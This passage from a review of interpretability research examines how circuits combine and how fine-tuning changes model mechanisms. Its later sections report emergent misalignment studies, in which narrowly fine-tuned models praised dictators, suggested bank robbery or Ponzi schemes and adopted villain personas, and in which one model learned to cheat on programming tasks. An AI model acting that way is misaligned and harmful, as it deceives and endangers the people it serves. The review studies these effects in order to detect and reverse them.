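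Adding a part to a working circuit can break it. Suppose a neuron fires when *u + v − w* is greater than 6, and *v* and *w* always rise and fall together in the full model, so that they cancel. The reverse circuit contains neither and fixes both at 4, so they still cancel. If the swap circuit contains *v* but not *w*, the union of the two circuits lets *v* vary while *w* stays fixed, and the neuron fires at the wrong times.

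The circuits in GPT-2 are consistent with this. When Chen and colleagues removed one of their two indirect-object circuits from the full network, the other lost only 96 of its connections. That second circuit has perfect accuracy when run by itself, but the remaining network's accuracy was only 46%, slightly below chance. Either the 96 lost connections were essential or the rest of the network interfered.

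The gains are harder to explain. Mondorf's team suggested that adding the reverse circuit shifts the repeat circuit's activations towards a state in which the model can do an echo, but did not test this. Another possibility is that the repeat circuit supplies the string and the reverse circuit supplies its last symbol, though this would not explain why the output then stops.

The union might also succeed just because it restores more of the full model, which performs echoes almost perfectly. The test input still contains the "echo" instruction, so any larger mask may happen to restore the parts that echo needs. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit would show whether the reverse circuit contributes anything special, but the paper reports no such control. The 78% is therefore good evidence that the union can do something neither circuit can do alone, but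 weaker evidence that it does so by combining their two procedures.

### From phonemes to syllables

In the largest attempt to join circuits so far, *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) studied the speech model HuBERT using recordings of two-sound English syllables by 20 speakers. With the method Yu's team developed, they found 39 circuits, one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detects only whether its own phoneme is present.

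Wei and colleagues mistakenly describe the string-editing experiments as "limited to synthetic toy models generated via Tracr", a tool that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. Mondorf's team used Tracr only to check their method on four small networks whose circuits they already knew. They ran the cross-task tests and formed the unions using the transformer they trained on data. However, that model was small and the data artificial, as they acknowledged.

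Wei's team also credit Yu's with joining pairs of GPT-2 circuits by simple union and keeping most of their accuracy. In HuBERT, simple unions of two vowel circuits did much worse than the separate circuits. One cause was size. Some circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, and the larger circuit dominates the union. The team therefore rescaled each circuit, block by block, where a block is one matrix of weights, one set of biases or the set of connections into one component:

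*scale = geometric mean of the circuits' densities / this circuit's density*

If two circuits keep 2% and 18% of a block, the geometric mean is 6%, so the method triples the first and divides the second by three. Because the method changes the strength of the parts it selects, the joined system is no longer strictly a piece of HuBERT.

The other cause was interference. To avoid it, the team went through the blocks one at a time and merged the circuits' masks for a block only if every phoneme's detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value. Otherwise, the circuits kept separate masks for that block.

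With many circuits, the order of merging matters. A CircuitTree first merges single phonemes into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, and records at each level which blocks the members share. If a block fails at a higher level, the phonemes below keep whatever sharing has already passed the test. For 15 vowels, this takes 59 evaluations per block, against 119 for adding one vowel at a time. It was also more accurate:

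| System | Accuracy on 15 vowels |
|---|---|
| Full HuBERT | 86.4% |
| Separate circuits | 82.3% |
| Merged, most similar first | 82.2% |
| Merged in balanced pairs | 81.8% |
| Merged one at a time | 77.9% |

The system transcribes a syllable by using another circuit to determine whether the vowel or the consonant comes first. One tree then identifies the vowel, another identifies the consonant, and a fixed template puts them in order. The system got 64.8% of syllables right, far above chance given up to 720 possible answers (24 consonants, 15 vowels and two orders). The same pipeline with 39 separate circuits scored 66.0%.

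That small difference shows that the circuits can share parts with little loss of performance. Since the unmerged circuits do slightly better, the result is not evidence that merging creates the ability to recognise syllables. That ability comes from the gate and the template, which the researchers designed. The paper gives no score for a syllable classifier trained directly on the full HuBERT, so the performance lost by using circuits instead of the full model is unknown for this task.

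All the phonemes share 30.3% of blocks. The abstract's figure of 99.5% of components includes blocks shared by only some of the phonemes. Because the method forces masks together whenever accuracy allows, even the 30.3% figure measures how much the circuits can share, and HuBERT itself may not use one mechanism for those phonemes.

### What a theory of composition would have to predict

Wei's method needs no theory because it tries each merge and keeps the ones that do no harm. Mondorf's team also learned what a union could do by running it. A theory would have to predict a union's accuracy from the two circuits and the weights that connect them. One hard case to predict, from the table of unions, is that adding the repeat circuit to the swap circuit raised accuracy on reversing to 56%, more than the 45% from adding the reverse circuit itself. Neither the names of the operations nor the overlap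 of the masks would suggest this result.

Such a theory would have to specify which activations each circuit needs to stay constant and which must vary together. It should then predict which strings a union of circuits gets wrong, what the union outputs instead, and how the result changes when the averages come from the second circuit's task. The indirect-object experiments met a similar standard within one circuit by predicting which wrong name the model would output.

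It would also have to cover circuits that work in sequence, as the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin do in Haiku. A union keeps two sets of parts active but doesn't specify that one should use the other's result. Researchers could test this directly in the string-editing model, because its training included instructions that apply one operation to the output of another. For example, reversing A B C D E and then swapping the ends gives A D C B E. If the union of the two circuits produced that string, and patching the reversed string between them changed the answer accordingly, the circuits would be acting as successive steps. Mondorf's team tested their unions only on one kind of operation at a time.

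## Fine-tuning for skills: entity tracking and arithmetic

Mondorf's team joined circuits in a network whose weights stayed the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and it could affect an existing mechanism in four ways:

| Effect | What happens to the old mechanism | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | The same parts take the same steps more accurately | The base model's circuit still works in the fine-tuned model, and works better there |
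| Rewiring | The same parts remain but exchange information differently | The circuit keeps its heads and MLP layers but not its connections |
| Covering | The old steps still run, and a small addition changes their result | Removing the addition brings back the old behaviour |
| Replacement | Other parts take over the task | Removing the old circuit no longer affects the task |

Training can also combine these effects, for example by strengthening a circuit and adding new parts to it.

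### Finding an object in a box

The best evidence that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms comes from entity tracking. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave language models a list of seven boxes and their contents, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple". The list names each object before its box, but the question names the box first, so a model cannot answer by finding an earlier copy of the question's wording and continuing it, as an induction head would.

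The base model, Llama-7B, got 66% of the answers right, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. The team also tested three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on people's conversations with a chatbot, did no better than the base model. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both fine-tuned on the same set of arithmetic problems, reached 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection with entity tracking.

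To find the circuit in Llama-7B, the team used path patching, the method that uncovered the indirect-object circuit. They ended up with 72 attention heads in four groups and left all the MLP layers in place. In the example, the circuit works as follows:

1. At the "F" in the list, *structure readers* collect information about that part of the list.
2. At the "F" in the question, *position detectors* use this information to work out where in the list the object is.
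3. At the last word of the prompt, *position transmitters* bring in that position.
4. *Value fetchers*, also at the last word, use the position to attend to "apple" and copy it to the output.

The middle groups could instead be passing on the object itself or the label of the box. To test this, the researchers saved activations from a prompt that lists a book, a cup and a computer and asks about the third box. They inserted these into a run on another prompt, which lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first box. Heads that carry the position should make the model answer "cross", the third object in the second prompt, while heads that carry the object should make it answer "computer". About 70% of the heads in each of the two middle groups carried the position. The structure readers did not respond to any of the tests, so the researchers named them after the words they attend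 to.

### The circuit after fine-tuning

The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
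| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads got at most 1% right, so fine-tuning had not replaced the circuit. In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the old circuit alone did better than the full Llama-7B.

However, the faithfulness scores overstate how complete the old circuit is, because they include what the base model could already do. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the models' accuracy by 16 percentage points, but the accuracy of the 72 heads alone rose by only 7 points in Goat and 6 in FLoat. When Prakash and colleagues searched these two models for circuits from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included roughly all of the original ones. The heads in each group had the same function as before. Fine-tuning had therefore strengthened the old circuit and added many more heads with the same functions.

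### Moving activations between models

To find the step that had improved, the team introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching moves an activation between two runs of one model on different texts. The new method uses the same text and different models:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, and replace the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
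3. Let the rest of the base model finish the calculation, and compare its accuracy with that of both original models.

The later layers of the base model could use the imported activations, which is further evidence that the models share a mechanism. They could not have done so if fine-tuning had changed the directions that represent a position or an object.

Copying the value fetchers' outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to theirs. The team concluded that the gain came mainly from these heads representing the correct object better. Value fetchers are the last step of the circuit, though, so their outputs also reflect any improvement in the earlier steps. The experiment shows that the gain passes through these heads, but it could have started earlier in the circuit.

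The result for the position transmitters is more informative, because the base model's own value fetchers still had to find the object. Importing the transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially, so part of the improvement must come from a better signal about position. One could measure how much the value fetchers themselves had improved by leaving them in the fine-tuned model and giving them position information from the base model.

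### Arithmetic that the base model could not do

Llama-7B could already find objects in boxes fairly well, and its fine-tuned versions had not been trained on that task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that found the indirect-object circuit, studied the opposite case in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They fine-tuned models directly on five kinds of mathematical problem that the base models usually got wrong. Their main model, Pythia-1.4B, solved 18% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 before fine-tuning and about 80% afterwards.

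The team saved copies of the model during fine-tuning and looked for a circuit in each one. The circuit's nodes were attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges were the connections between them. The researchers estimated the effect of corrupting each edge and kept the top 5%. They then measured how much the circuit changed from one saved copy to the next:

*change rate = (1/n) Σ (number of changes between copies t and t + 1) / (number in the first circuit)*

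The sum runs over the *n* steps between copies, and the team calculated the rate separately for nodes and edges. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and their number fell as training went on. Edges also changed more than nodes in two larger models, and when the team updated all the weights instead of using a fine-tuning method that needs less compute.

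Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning builds a new circuit mainly by changing the connections, or edges, between existing components. But their method makes this result likely whatever training does. A head stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges is in the top 5%, so it could lose nine out of ten edges and still count as unchanged. The rate of edge change also counts an edge twice if it drops out and later returns. The comparison would have been stronger if the team had subtracted the changes that appear when they repeat the circuit search on the same model with slightly different problems.

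### Choosing where to fine-tune

The team also tested whether the changed edges were useful for anything. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the method that had produced Goat-7B. LoRA leaves each original matrix of weights *W* as it is and trains a small correction to it:

*W′ = W + s · BA*

Here *s* is a fixed scaling factor, *A* is a matrix with only *r* rows, and *B* is a matrix with only *r* columns. The number *r* is the rank of the correction. If *W* has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 32,000. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but takes more memory to train.

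LoRA normally uses the same rank in every layer. The researchers instead fine-tuned the model once, found the five layers where edges had changed most, and started again with rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 elsewhere. As a control, they gave the higher rank to five random layers. They also ran ordinary LoRA at rank 16, which trains slightly more parameters.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | Random layers | Layers with changed edges |
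|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% |

The chosen layers beat the random ones on every task, by an average of 4 percentage points. Because the random layers had exactly the same number of parameters, this is better evidence than the change rates that the edges reveal something about learning. But part of the gain may come from the learning rates, which the team set separately for the chosen layers. Their description of the settings does not say whether the random layers got the same rates. They also did not try the simpler method of picking the layers whose weights had changed most, which needs no circuits. The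 circuit-based method requires a full round of fine-tuning before it can choose the layers, so it saves parameters but not necessarily time.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Wang and colleagues contrast their result with that of Prakash and colleagues, and attribute the difference to how well the models could do the task before fine-tuning. If a model can already do the task, training can improve the existing mechanism, but if it mostly fails, training has to build a new one. This is plausible, because a circuit that faithfully reproduces a model with 18% accuracy mostly reproduces wrong answers, so there may have been no working procedure to strengthen.

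But the two studies also measured different things. Prakash's team did not track edges, and their test, like the one for the indirect-object circuit, removed only whole heads, so it would not have detected rewiring within the circuit. Wang's team tracked edges but did not work out what the heads do, so some of the changed edges may carry the same information by a slightly different route. In both studies, the important heads largely stayed the same. The results are compatible if fine-tuning keeps the parts and their functions but changes many of the connections between them.

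Applying both methods to the same models would settle much of this. Wang's tasks also allow a partial test of whether prior ability explains the difference between the studies. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B had an accuracy of 47% on additions and subtractions up to 100, but only 10% on those up to 500. If prior ability is the explanation, the edges should change less for the smaller range. The team measured change rates for both ranges but did not compare them with initial accuracy.

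### Wrappers over old abilities

The base model's abilities were uncertain in both studies because nobody had designed its circuits. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by using Tracr to build some of their models from written programs. They trained other small models on strings produced by an artificial grammar, so they knew which abilities the training data required.

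In one experiment, the base model could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string, and fine-tuning taught it to count another letter. Suppose it starts by counting *a*s and has to learn to count *b*s. In some of the training data, the researchers made the two counts differ by a constant:

*number of bs = number of as + q*

With *q* = 2, a string with three *a*s has five *b*s. The model can then get every training example right by counting the *a*s, as before, and adding 2. On a new string with three *a*s and one *b*, it will still answer 5.

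Jain and colleagues called such an addition a wrapper. If *f* is the old ability and *g* is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes *g(f(x))*. They found that fine-tuning often produced wrappers and rarely changed the ability underneath. Three kinds of evidence supported this:

- Pruning a few weights or neurons, often in the later half of the network, made the model return to its old task and fail at the new one.
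- A simple probe could still read the old answer from the model's activations.
- Further training on some of the original data brought the old ability back after only a few updates.

The pruning result is the most convincing because it would be expected if fine-tuning had covered the old ability, but not if fine-tuning had replaced it. The probe shows only that the old answer is present. Quick relearning suggests an ability survived, but only if a model that never had it would take longer to learn it.

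The researchers designed these tasks to make a shortcut available and used a small learning rate, as developers usually do when fine-tuning. The experiments therefore show what training does when a small change to a result the model already computes is enough. Tests on language models trained on simple children's stories supported this conclusion in a more realistic setting.

### From next-token prediction to masked diffusion

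Researchers can also retrain a language model to generate text in a different way. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Training one from scratch is expensive, so some developers convert an ordinary model that predicts the next token. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two converted models with their originals, Dream with Qwen2.5-7B and DiffuLLaMA with LLaMA-2-7B.

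They used four tasks. Two depend only on earlier text: identifying the indirect object, and naming a year later than one already mentioned. The other two depend on the text as a whole. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, for example by writing 6 × (8 − 4) to get 24, so the right first number depends on the rest of the expression. In the last, it fills in a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence. To check this grouping, the team measured how much less uncertain a diffusion model became about a token when it was also given the text that follows.

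For each model and task, the researchers kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. They also calculated the average depth of the important parts, weighting each layer *l* by its total estimated effect *Aₗ*:

*average depth = Σ l Aₗ / Σ Aₗ*

The table shows roughly how many connections each pair shared, calculated from the published overlap scores, and the average depth before and after conversion.

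| Task | Shared, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Shared, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues concluded that conversion mostly keeps old mechanisms where they still suit the task and reorganises the others. Their results on layer depth fit this conclusion better than their results on shared connections. On both tasks that depend on the whole text, the important parts moved to much earlier layers. But Dream shared more connections with Qwen on the missing-phrase task than on the indirect-object task.

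The depths for the missing phrase are also less certain than they look. Dream's main test used three filling-in steps and gave an average layer of 3.8. A separate check with two and four steps gave an average of about 10.6, which is still earlier than Qwen's 13.7, but by much less.

Ablations support the two extreme cases. On the indirect-object task, removing the connections that a pair of models shared reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared connections left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, removing selected parts in layers 2 to 8 of a diffusion model reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while removing random parts or later layers left it at 89.4%. This test probably used a selected set of problems, because the initial 91.2% is far above the 47.7% that Dream, the better of the two, achieved on the full Countdown set.

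Countdown is the closest of these cases to replacement. Small overlap alone would not show this, because the two indirect-object circuits that Chen's team found in GPT-2 also had little in common, but the move to early layers makes replacement more likely. However, the Countdown analysis covered only problems that both models in a pair solved, about a fifth of the set, and the 1,000 connections are not complete circuits. Conversion also changes the training data, the objective and the direction in which the model can attend, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the shift.

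### Reinforcement learning

In all the studies described so far except the diffusion one, fine-tuning meant training a model to reproduce given text, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Because these updates are based on answers the model can already produce, one might expect them to preserve more of its mechanisms than supervised fine-tuning does.

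Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, tested this by using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. They looked for a circuit of attention heads in the base model and in each trained version. The circuit after reinforcement learning contained about 68% of the heads in the base circuit, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. The supervised model learned the new task faster but lost more of its earlier abilities.

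These circuits are very large, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. The base circuit contains 297 heads, just over half of the model's heads. A random set as large as the supervised model's circuit would contain about 46% of the base circuit's heads, so an overlap of 52% is only slightly above chance. For the reinforcement learning model's circuit, the overlap expected by chance is about 51%. Attributing the whole difference to training would also require knowing how closely two searches of the same model agree.

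The team found the circuits using chemistry questions, so the overlap concerns the mechanism for the new task and does not show what happened to the mechanisms behind the abilities the model lost. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning started from the supervised model or the base model. The paper describes the reinforcement-learning model as a continuation of the supervised one, but its plot of the circuits during training shows both starting from the base model.

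Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models on mathematics problems that both models in a pair could solve. They estimated how much removing each connection between whole attention and MLP layers would change the loss. In three pairs, reinforcement learning on the model's own answers generally increased these estimated effects and spread them over more connections. The changes were weaker or inconsistent in the fourth pair, where the model was trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

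The pattern had exceptions even among the first three pairs. On one set of college-level problems, the average effect in DeepSeek's model fell slightly in three of four settings. Larger effects would be consistent with strengthening, but they don't show that the model still follows the same steps. To test that, researchers would have to identify what the model's parts do before and after training, as Prakash's team did for the boxes.

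### Predicting the outcome

All these studies explain a change after it has happened. Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI should be able to forecast a model's properties from how developers plan to train it. Developers can already forecast a large model's loss fairly well by extrapolating from smaller models, but they can't do the same for its circuits.

The experiments suggest that the base model's existing skill at a task might help predict the effect of fine-tuning, although its answers may understate that skill, since a wrapper can hide an ability that is still there. Another possible predictor is whether a small change to an existing result would fit the training data, as it did when the model could count *a*s and add 2. If so, a wrapper is likely, and the model will probably fail on data where the shortcut doesn't work. Whether the answer depends on later text seems to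 matter most for conversion to diffusion, and researchers could estimate this beforehand with another diffusion model.

In the experiment on science questions, the heads that mattered most to the base model were not the ones that changed most under either kind of training. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of the base circuit even though its output probabilities had moved further from the base model's, so similar outputs were not a reliable sign of similar circuits.

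Wang and colleagues came closest to a prediction in an experiment on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. They combined the circuits for addition and subtraction with those for multiplication and division, and used the result to choose which layers got a higher LoRA rank, without first fine-tuning the model on two-step problems. Accuracy reached 65.5%, compared with 62.3% when they chose layers at random and 67.2% when they used the circuit for the two-step task itself. The separate circuits therefore gave some indication of where training would be useful, but not of what procedure the model would learn.

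A stricter test would start with a base model whose circuit for a task is already known. Before fine-tuning it, researchers would write down which heads should keep their functions, which connections should change, and which activations should still work when moved between the base and fine-tuned models. They would also predict the wrong answers the fine-tuned model would give on unfamiliar inputs. The counting experiment shows that such predictions are possible when the old ability and the shortcut are both known.

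## Fine-tuning for conduct: toxicity and emergent misalignment

Developers also fine-tune models to change their conduct, for instance to stop them from insulting people. They need to know whether training removed the mechanism behind the old behaviour or only suppressed it, because a suppressed behaviour may return. Researchers have looked for what changed inside models that became less toxic after fine-tuning, and inside models that began to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

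### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which often continues a hostile prompt with insults or obscenities. They first looked for the neurons responsible. One can write what a neuron adds to the residual stream *x* as

*σ(k · x) v*

where *σ* is the non-linear function, the key vector *k* determines when the neuron fires, and the value vector *v* sets the direction of its output. The team trained a probe that told toxic comments from others with 94% accuracy, then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. The strongest of these raised the scores of swear words and insults. Subtracting just one such vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 provocative prompts.

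The team then fine-tuned the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of continuations, with the harmless one preferred over the toxic one. DPO makes the preferred continuation more probable relative to the other, with both probabilities compared to those from a frozen copy of the original model. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

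The weights had barely moved. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, and the toxic neurons still had almost the same keys and values. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset *δ* in the residual stream, so a toxic neuron now received

*k · (x + δ) = k · x + k · δ*

If *k · δ* is negative, the neuron fires less even though its own weights have not changed. The team did measure lower average activations in the toxic neurons after training.

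The offset came from thousands of apparently idle neurons. Most value vectors in the earlier layers had moved in the opposite direction to *δ*, but a neuron that is "off" in GPT-2 usually has a small negative activation instead of zero. This negative activation reverses the effect of the change in the neuron's value vector, so each neuron pushed the residual stream slightly in the direction of *δ*.

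To check that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven of them by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its original level. They concluded that training had bypassed the toxic components without removing them, the effect called covering in the previous section. Jain's team had found compact wrappers, often late in the network, whereas this change ran through many layers. Lee's team suspected that the change was spread out because the frozen copy discourages large changes anywhere.

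The test with seven neurons shows that they can still produce toxic text after DPO, but not that DPO worked by reducing their activations. Multiplying *k* by ten does not change the sign of *k · x*, so the neurons fire on the same inputs as before, only much more strongly.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons. They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models with DPO and recorded each model's average neuron activations afterwards. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to those averages. If DPO worked mainly by quietening these neurons, this patch should have produced most of its effect.

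| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of DPO's effect. The scores do not match those of Lee's team because they come from a different toxicity classifier. Yang and colleagues found that DPO changed activations slightly across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons added less in the toxic direction and the rest added more, leaving a net reduction.

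They sorted the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after training into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two (last column of the table). A large effect is to be expected, because the groups include, by definition, every neuron whose toxic contribution fell, which is about half the MLP neurons in the model, and exclude those whose contribution rose.

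A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses nothing from the DPO-trained model. The team took 55% of the neurons in the original model, weakened toxic contributions by 1% and strengthened the opposite ones by the same factor. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the quality of the text fell somewhat. Small, widespread shifts are therefore enough to make a model much less toxic.

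Both teams agree that the toxic components survive training, but they disagree about what the offset does. In Lee's account, it makes later neurons fire less. In Yang's, most of it reaches the output directly and lowers the scores of toxic words whether or not those neurons fire. Someone who monitored only a list of toxic neurons would miss most of the change and most of the ways it could be reversed.

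### From insecure code to general misconduct

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made language models behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialised for code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions, at 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance.

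Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The code requested for teaching was as insecure as the code that produced the effect, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After GPT-4o was trained on bad advice about car maintenance, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

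Reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment. The team rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers. The model became misaligned in general, even though the reward was a single score and gave it no malicious text to imitate. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

Narrow fine-tuning may cause broad misalignment by eroding a model's earlier safety training, which is the explanation *Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours. Erosion can't fully explain the effect, because the OpenAI team also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. That version started with a misalignment score of 7%, confined to a few areas, and became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

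### The persona features

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of its middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen across nine misaligned versions, and kept 1,000 candidates. They then tested these by steering, as Anthropic had done with its Golden Gate Bridge feature. Steering strengthens or weakens a feature by adding or subtracting a multiple of its direction. The team steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

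The strongest of the ten features is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that use role-play to try to get around a model's rules. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several others relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

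The first result was partly guaranteed, because the researchers had picked these features for their ability to cause misalignment. The second result is better evidence, because the fine-tuned models had become misaligned without any steering.

According to Wang and colleagues, misconduct spreads because a model learns during its original training to imitate many kinds of speaker, including dishonest and malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the features for such speakers, because that makes the bad advice more probable. A speaker who gives bad advice about cars will also behave badly on other subjects, so the model does too.

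Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which one of the sarcasm features could produce. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misconduct. Features can also contribute to misalignment by weakening. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice and tested whether strengthening them would restore good conduct. A misaligned model may therefore have lost part of its helpful assistant persona as well as gained a new persona.

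The toxic persona feature also served as an early warning. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Broad misconduct appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but still passed the main misalignment test. However, the researchers already knew what kind of misconduct they were looking for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise their importance.

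### Undoing the damage

The team then trained a misaligned GPT-4o on good examples. After 35 updates on secure code, with four examples in each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. That makes 140 examples, but the paper gives the number needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on correct health advice reduced the misalignment rate to 0.5%, even though the original misalignment came from training on code.

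On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misconduct were still above their original level after 180 updates. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice seems to have stopped the misconduct from spreading to other subjects but left more of the insecure coding in place. Jain's test of how quickly an old ability returns could help show whether the misconduct was gone or only hidden.

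### Crosscoders and features that only look new

The studies of toxicity and of personas are both model diffing. The OpenAI team's autoencoder learned its features from text that GPT-4o had seen before fine-tuning, so it can show that an existing feature has become more active, but not that fine-tuning has created a new one.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models:

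*base model's activations ≈ c + Σ fⱼ dⱼ*

*fine-tuned model's activations ≈ c′ + Σ fⱼ d′ⱼ*

For a given text, feature *j* has the same strength *fⱼ* in both models, but its direction is *dⱼ* in the base model and *d′ⱼ* in the fine-tuned model. The terms *c* and *c′* are constants. If *dⱼ* has length zero, the feature contributes nothing to the description of the base model and appears to be new.

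Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features exist in both models. The fault lies in the usual sparsity penalty,

*Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)*

where ‖ ‖ stands for length. If a feature is present in the base model but weak, training can save on the penalty by shrinking *dⱼ* to zero and leaving the feature in the reconstruction error.

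The penalty also doesn't favor one shared feature over two separate ones for a concept that both models represent. With directions of length 1, the penalty is *f*(1 + 1) = 2*f* for a shared feature and *f* + *f* = 2*f* for two separate features, one for each model. If the crosscoder learns separate features, fine-tuning appears to have replaced an old feature with a new one.

To detect these errors, the researchers measured how well a supposedly new feature could explain the base model's activations. They looked for the multiple *β* that minimises

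*Σ ‖β fⱼ d′ⱼ − base model's activations‖²*

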